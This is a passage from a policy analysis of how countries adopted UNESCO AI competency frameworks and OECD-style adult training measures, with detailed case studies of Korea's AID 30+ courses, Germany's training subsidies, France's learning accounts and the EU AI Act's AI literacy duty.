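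Miao gives a higher figure of more than 50 countries that, by UNESCO's count, were developing or completing national AI competency frameworks. UNESCO also counted over 1,500 policymakers from about 130 countries trained in its seminars. "Developing" could cover any stage from a first meeting to a final draft. Whitehead describes Egypt as one of the first countries to launch a nationally adapted framework for teachers, which suggests that few of the 50 had finished by July 2026.

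These figures show that AI frameworks have become popular, but not how many governments worked from UNESCO's. The review could be used to find out. If, for example, 20 of the 38 named UNESCO as a source and eight of those also kept its dimensions or levels, the eight would be likely adaptations and the other 12 would be citations. The remaining 18 would have no documented link to UNESCO. The summary by 江 doesn't give this breakdown.

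The reviewers recommend teaching teachers AI literacy together with lesson design, both before and after they qualify. They also want realistic examples for each subject and small pilots, with an evaluation of the teaching before wider use. A ministry would learn much more from that evaluation than from another framework. In a September article, Education International had already complained of a "dizzying number" of AI indexes, frameworks and indicators.

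### Saved work or imported priorities?

Countries with few specialists have the strongest case for sharing a framework. A small education ministry may have nobody who can write 15 competencies on AI, but UNESCO offers a free text that experts have already reviewed. Maïmouna Sissoko Touré, who coordinates the KIX Africa 21 Hub, told TechAfrica News that a framework also "guides teacher training" and "harmonizes practices". If Côte d'Ivoire and a neighbour used the same levels, for example, they could share a French-language course and split the cost.

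Education International's article warned that frameworks can promote more AI use and data collection. A subtler risk is that outside support changes what a ministry works on. When Abdel Latif met UNESCO officials in June 2026, the agenda also included crowded classrooms and a shortage of teachers in core subjects (Egypt Independent). An Egyptian maths teacher with one free week for training might help her pupils more by studying how to teach a large class. But if a foreign partner pays for AI courses and nobody pays for courses on teaching large classes, she will take the AI course.

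Miao, UNESCO's own specialist, shares some of these concerns. He warns of "AI-driven colonization", urges countries to reclaim their "intellectual sovereignty", and advises governments to weigh AI against other priorities before promoting it to teachers.

Teachers who follow the framework learn to see through hype, test and compare tools for themselves, and collect open-source alternatives, so it does not particularly favor companies. Company influence is a greater danger in the training that follows, because a company has little reason to teach people when to reject its products. Egypt could adopt all of UNESCO's competencies and still end up with teachers who know only the software of the company that trained them.

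Someone could check this by sitting in on the courses that Huawei, Microsoft and the others provide, and noting whether teachers compare products from different makers and whether anyone discusses not using AI at all. If so, the partnerships are giving Egypt training it might otherwise have had to pay for. If not, the critics are right on their most important point.

Singapore's IAL limited dependence in another way, by combining European, UNESCO and academic sources and taking something different from each. The sources are free, so a poorer country could do the same if it had a few people with time to read them. That would cost much less than training a workforce, for which governments find outside money hardest to refuse.

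On balance, sharing frameworks seems worthwhile because it reduces costs, mostly in drafting, and governments can change the text. But the bigger costs and risks come later. Governments could make those risks easier to judge by publishing a page with each national version that lists what they kept, changed and dropped, and who paid for the drafting and training.

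## How governments' adult training policies relate to OECD advice

The OECD's influence on adult training policy is hard to trace, because governments were using vouchers, learning accounts and wage subsidies long before the OECD recommended them for the AI age. The best-known schemes in South Korea, Germany and France all seem to have begun as national policies, which the OECD later described to other countries. UNESCO's influence on a national framework is easier to spot, because the framework may keep UNESCO's levels or list of competencies. The clearest official citation of an OECD text on AI skills is in EU law, but that text is a framework for schools.

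### How advice travels in both directions

The OECD advises governments most directly through country reviews, in which its analysts study one country's policies and suggest changes. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Korea* offers Korean policymakers "a menu of options" drawn from practice elsewhere, and is also intended to help other governments learn from Korea. The OECD also prepares national skills strategies with individual governments, which are broader and usually involve several ministries.

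Ministers also compare policies in person. For the Istanbul summit in April 2026, the OECD (2026) promised "candid and open exchanges" and supplied examples to discuss, including Australia's free technical courses and Norway's committee on skill needs. Such conversations can change a policy without leaving a document for researchers to find.

Published data put pressure on governments more slowly. If a country's adults train much less than adults in neighbouring countries, unions and opposition parties can quote the figure for years. National bodies also pass on the OECD's conclusions. For example, MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, summarised *Skills in the AI Age* for local readers, though this doesn't show that Malta acted on the report.

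The OECD often relies on a country's own information when it presents that country's scheme as an example to others. The OECD's *Skills in the AI Age* cites a blog post by Korea's education ministry and the German labour ministry's pages on three training laws. A ministry's account of its own scheme can therefore reach other governments with the OECD's authority before anyone has tested whether the scheme works.

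The OECD attributes the progress of Ireland and Estonia to long-term reforms that combined financial incentives, training leave, work with employers and quality checks. That is plausible, but both countries changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered most.

### Korea's courses for people over 30

Korea announced its AI-Digital 30+ project (AID 30+) on 16 October 2024. The government planned to spend more than 110 billion won ($80 million) to reach about 660,000 adults (Choi, 2024, *National-level AI, digital education to be launched for adults over 30*). That is about $120 a person, so most participants could expect only short or online training.

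One part of the project was a voucher worth 350,000 won a year for 10,000 people, or 1.5% of the target. Another was a network of 100 universities and colleges with courses for adults (Asia Economy's *Enhancing Adult AI and Digital Skills*). The education ministry, 교육부 in Korean, set the rules for the most intensive courses in 교육부's *2025년 대학 중심의 평생학습 온라인 공개강좌 활성화 기본계획(안)* (2025):

- They are for employed people aged 30 or over, though universities may also admit jobseekers.
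- They last about four weeks, on evenings and weekends, and usually combine online lessons with practice in person.
- About 20 universities across the country teach around 240 people each per year.
- Each university receives about 130 million won.
- Participants take an initial assessment, complete a practical project and earn a digital badge.

At full enrolment, this would train 4,800 people at about 540,000 won each. In one sample course, designers learn to gather material with ChatGPT and automate repetitive tasks. A further ten universities were to offer sets of online courses. Thirty universities took part in the first year, and the ministry planned a large expansion in 2026 (The Korea Times' *Gov’t expands university-led AI, digital training for working adults*).

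These courses were meant to teach AI and digital skills from the start, but the voucher is older. Asia Economy reports that the ministry had run it since 2018 to narrow gaps in learning caused by social and economic circumstances. Lee's *Lifetime Education Voucher Beneficiaries Expanded to 15,000* reports that 15,000 low-income adults received it in 2021. AID 30+ added a version for digital courses. Korea also had a learning card for vocational training, which Development Asia's *How Korea's National Learning Card Expanded Access to Lifelong Learning* describes as a Korean-style individual learning account.

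An OECD review came before AID 30+, so Korea is a useful case for testing the OECD's influence.

| Date | Korean policy | OECD publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Learning card | |
| 2018 | Lifelong education voucher | |
| After August 2020 | | Guidance on adult learning in Korea |
| October 2024 | Announcement of AID 30+ | |
| 2025 | First university courses under AID 30+ | Review of AI and the Korean labour market |
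| July 2026 | | *Skills in the AI Age*, which cites the ministry's post on AID 30+ |

The first review came early enough to have influenced AID 30+, but the Ministry of Education gave other reasons. It cited a World Economic Forum forecast that AI would disrupt the work of 44% of workers by 2028, and a Korean survey in which 79% of employees were willing to take vocational courses at a university. The ministry did not mention the OECD in its statement of reasons. At the launch, it pointed to a decline in digital skills that begins in people's thirties. The OECD published its low participation figure for Korea in *Trends in Adult Learning* nine months after the launch.

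Korean officials had probably read the OECD's guidance, which already described Korea's spending on adult learning (OECD). Even so, AID 30+ counts as parallel policy unless someone finds a document connecting it to that guidance.

Universities must assess whether participants' digital skills have improved, and the ministry reviews each project before extending its funding. If the ministry published those results, other governments would learn much more than they can from a blog post. It would be even better to ask the designers' employers, a few months later, whether the course had changed the designers' work.

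### Germany's training subsidies

The OECD cites three German laws: the Qualification Opportunities Act of 2019, the Work of Tomorrow Act of 2020, and a 2024 act to strengthen support for vocational training and skills. None has AI in its title, and the first two predate ChatGPT. Germany built a general subsidy for training employees, and the OECD later included it among policies for the AI age. An advantage of this approach is that officials don't have to guess which skills firms will need, since the same subsidy can fund a course on AI or on heat pumps.

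Suppose a small firm pays a clerk €20 an hour and sends her on the shortest eligible course, which lasts 120 hours. Her wages for those hours come to €2,400. The state pays 75% of that, or €1,800, plus the course fees. The firm pays the other €600 and loses three weeks of her work. It will probably do this for someone it wants to keep, but perhaps not for a warehouse worker on a temporary contract. One would need to know which workers firms sent on courses before judging how well the laws serve adults with low skills.

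The OECD's references show that it used German documents, but they don't rule out earlier OECD influence on the German government. A researcher could look for that influence in the explanatory memorandum attached to each bill, where the government might well have cited OECD advice if it had relied on it.

### France's learning accounts

The OECD regularly cites France's individual learning account, the *compte personnel de formation* (CPF), as an example. The OECD's *Making lifelong learning work for everyone* presents it as a way to lower financial barriers, and a comparison of 28 education systems lists France and Portugal as countries that give learners entitlements (OECD).

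A 2018 law converted France's personal training account (CPF) from hours into euros. People who work at least half time receive €500 a year, or €800 if they lack even a basic vocational certificate, according to the training company Cegos (2026). They choose and buy courses directly through an app. In 2025, 1.1 million people used their accounts for 1.2 million courses (Frémont, *La formation professionnelle financée par le CPF en 2025*, 2026). The cost was €1.8 billion, according to a French Senate report (*La régulation du compte personnel de formation (CPF)*, 2026).

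The account was not intended for AI training. Computing of all kinds made up only 7% of courses in 2025, compared with 23% for ordinary car licences.

The evidence that training improves careers is weak. The Sénat cites a 2023 study by the labour ministry's statisticians, which found that 35% of jobseekers were in work eight or nine months after their course. Some of them would have found work anyway, and the figure is not compared with the rate for similar people who did not train. Only 57% of people who enrol complete their course successfully, mainly because many drop out. Fraud has cost between €43 million and €250 million a year. In one common scheme, the account holder and the provider share the money for a course that never takes place.

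The Sénat says France's 2018 reform was meant to simplify the old system and give each person control of their training, and does not mention OECD advice. The OECD came to use France as an example, but there is no sign that the idea for the reform came from the OECD.

### France raises the price

France has since moved away from the OECD's advice on cost. In its issues paper of 25 March 2026, the OECD listed lowering financial barriers as one way to make training more accessible. A week later, France raised the fee that most account holders pay for each course to €150.

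The fee had started at €100 in May 2024, according to L'Hôtellerie Restauration's *Est-il obligatoire de payer pour utiliser son CPF ?*. Jobseekers and people with outside funding are exempt. In February 2026, the Ministère du Travail et des Solidarités' *Décret no 2026-127 du 24 février 2026* also limited how much of an account people could spend on certain courses. The limit is €1,500 for most short certificates in subjects such as languages and computing. Full occupational qualifications and certificates in basic skills have no such limit (Comundi).

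The average computing course cost €2,430 in 2025. An office worker who chose a course at that price from the capped list would need at least €930 from another source, however much she had saved in her account.

The government mainly wanted to control spending and reduce fraud. The Senate estimates that the changes since 2024 save almost €1 billion a year (Sénat). In *CPF : 150 € pour se former* (2026), the trade union federation CGT objected that the government was making workers pay for the crisis. Parliament was also divided. A National Assembly committee adopted an amendment to delete the new limits from the budget bill (Godard, Bouloux and colleagues, 2025, *Amendement no II-AS58*). The Senate also removed the savings, and a later amendment proposed to restore them (Assemblée nationale). The bill would originally have excluded skills assessments from the account (France compétences, 2026),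 but in the end people could still spend up to €1,600 on one.

Frémont's figures give an early idea of the effect of the first fee:

| Courses started by | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered jobseekers | 472,040 | 515,557 | +9% |
| Everyone else | 914,880 | 719,860 | −21% |
| Total | 1,386,920 | 1,235,417 | −11% |

People who were not registered jobseekers, most of whom had to pay the fee, took far fewer courses, while registered jobseekers, who were exempt, took more. But the fee applies to each course, so it encourages people to combine short courses into one. The average course length among those who were not registered jobseekers rose from 53 hours to 65. Multiplying courses by average length gives a fall of only about 4% in their total training hours. New limits on driving licences and the end of funding for some business courses also affected the 2025 figures, so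 the effect of the fee alone is uncertain.

The Sénat reports that the fee seems to have slightly reduced use by people below managerial level. A flat fee was likely to discourage this group, which is the wrong one to lose.

France departs only partly from the OECD's advice, because the OECD also wants employers to share the cost of learning accounts. Since the app began, public money has covered 91.5% of the cost, account holders 4.5%, and employers and other funders 4.1%. The Sénat's rapporteur wants employers, industries and regions to contribute much more. That would bring France closer to the OECD's position, though his argument is about France's budget.

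### The EU's AI literacy rule

The AI Act gives employers in the EU a stronger reason to train people than any OECD report, because it is binding. Article 4 originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff were AI literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, weakened this duty (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

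These organisations must now take steps to "support the development of AI literacy" among their employees and anyone else who operates AI on their behalf. They must consider what these people already know, where the system will be used, and whom it will affect, but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission and member states must support these organisations, especially smaller firms, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The EU's AI Board, which brings member states together, must recommend common objectives.

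Lawmakers considered the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on small firms. In *EU AI Act* (2026), KI-Campus, a German platform for learning about AI, welcomed the decision to keep a duty at all. But it is now harder to tell when an employer has breached the duty. A recruitment agency that uses AI to sort applications could probably comply by offering a suitable course on bias, even if some recruiters learned little from it.

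The AI Act dates from 2024, so it cannot explain the French account or the first two German laws. It may explain some of the AI courses European employers have bought since.

The 2026 amendment also has a documented link to the OECD. In a recital, a passage explaining the reasons for a law, the European Union suggests that the Commission and member states could draw on the AI literacy framework for schools. The framework's draft came out six months before the Commission proposed the amendment, and the final version came out three weeks before lawmakers adopted it.

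The recital cites the framework, but this is weak evidence of OECD influence. The Commission helped produce the framework, the recital does not require anyone to use it, and the amendment was made because of the burden on employers.

### Worker shortages and domestic politics

Ageing is another likely cause of these policies. Korea's education ministry gave low birth rates and ageing as reasons for universities to teach more adults. According to the OECD, Korea's population is on course to halve over the next six decades. Universities with fewer 18-year-olds to recruit also have their own reason to seek older students. The OECD uses much the same argument about ageing to promote adult training, so Korean policy could easily resemble its advice without being based on it.

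Domestic plans also influenced these policies. Before AID 30+, the Korean government had set a target of more than 200 online courses in AI and related fields by 2025, up from 127 in 2021. The successor to the minister who launched the intensive courses included them in his own plans in November 2025 (Asia Economy's *Minister Choi Gyojin*). In France, the need to save money was more urgent than any international recommendation.

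Unlike budgets and election promises, OECD advice comes with no deadlines. It probably has the most effect when a minister already wants to act and needs a policy design or an argument to use with the finance ministry.

### Reaching adults with low skills

Across OECD countries, 19% of adults with little education take part in learning, compared with 54% of the most educated (OECD). The French account seems to reach less educated adults better than most schemes do. About 58% of its users have no qualification above the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving certificate, and 79% are not managers. These figures do not prove that it reaches people who read poorly, because some people without degrees read very well. They also need to be compared with figures for the whole workforce.

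The account probably appeals to people partly because it pays for things they already want. The Sénat complains that too few courses lead to an occupational qualification, and that many people learn to drive for personal reasons. But a driving licence may improve the job prospects of a cleaner in a village without a bus more than a course on AI would. Since 2026, employed people have been able to use the account for a car licence only if another funder contributes. If France replaces popular courses with ones it considers strategic, it may lose some of the learners that other countries find hardest to attract.

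Korea has gone in a different direction with its vouchers. The original voucher was for people on low incomes, but in Gyeonggi province anyone aged 30 or over can apply for the AI and digital version, whatever they earn (Asia Economy). Busan still describes the vouchers as a way to reduce inequality in lifelong learning (Busan Metropolitan City). Open access means people do not have to prove they are poor, but places are limited, and confident people who follow government announcements are likely to apply first. The university courses are even less likely to reach someone who struggles to read, because they are mainly for people in work and are set at a higher level.

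Other Korean measures look more promising for this group. AID 30+ also increased the number of institutions teaching everyday digital tasks, such as using banking apps and ordering from a kiosk, from 90 to 114. A mobile classroom brings digital lessons near people's homes, and the ministry plans practice sessions in banks and shops (Asia Economy's *Digital Literacy Gap Widens by Region, Education, and Income*). People who come to learn how to pay a bill could also learn to recognise fake messages that claim to be from their bank.

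The EU rule covers only people who work with AI for an organisation. A hospital that uses AI to read scans has to support its radiographers' AI literacy, but not that of a porter who never operates the system. The rule also does not cover unemployed people.

France could test whether popular courses are a good way to teach AI literacy. One of the ten most common choices on the French training account is a forklift certificate, which takes 23 hours and costs €750 on average. The government could pay for two extra hours on AI and fraud in half of these courses, chosen at random, and check a month later whether the drivers who took them were better than the others at spotting a fake message.
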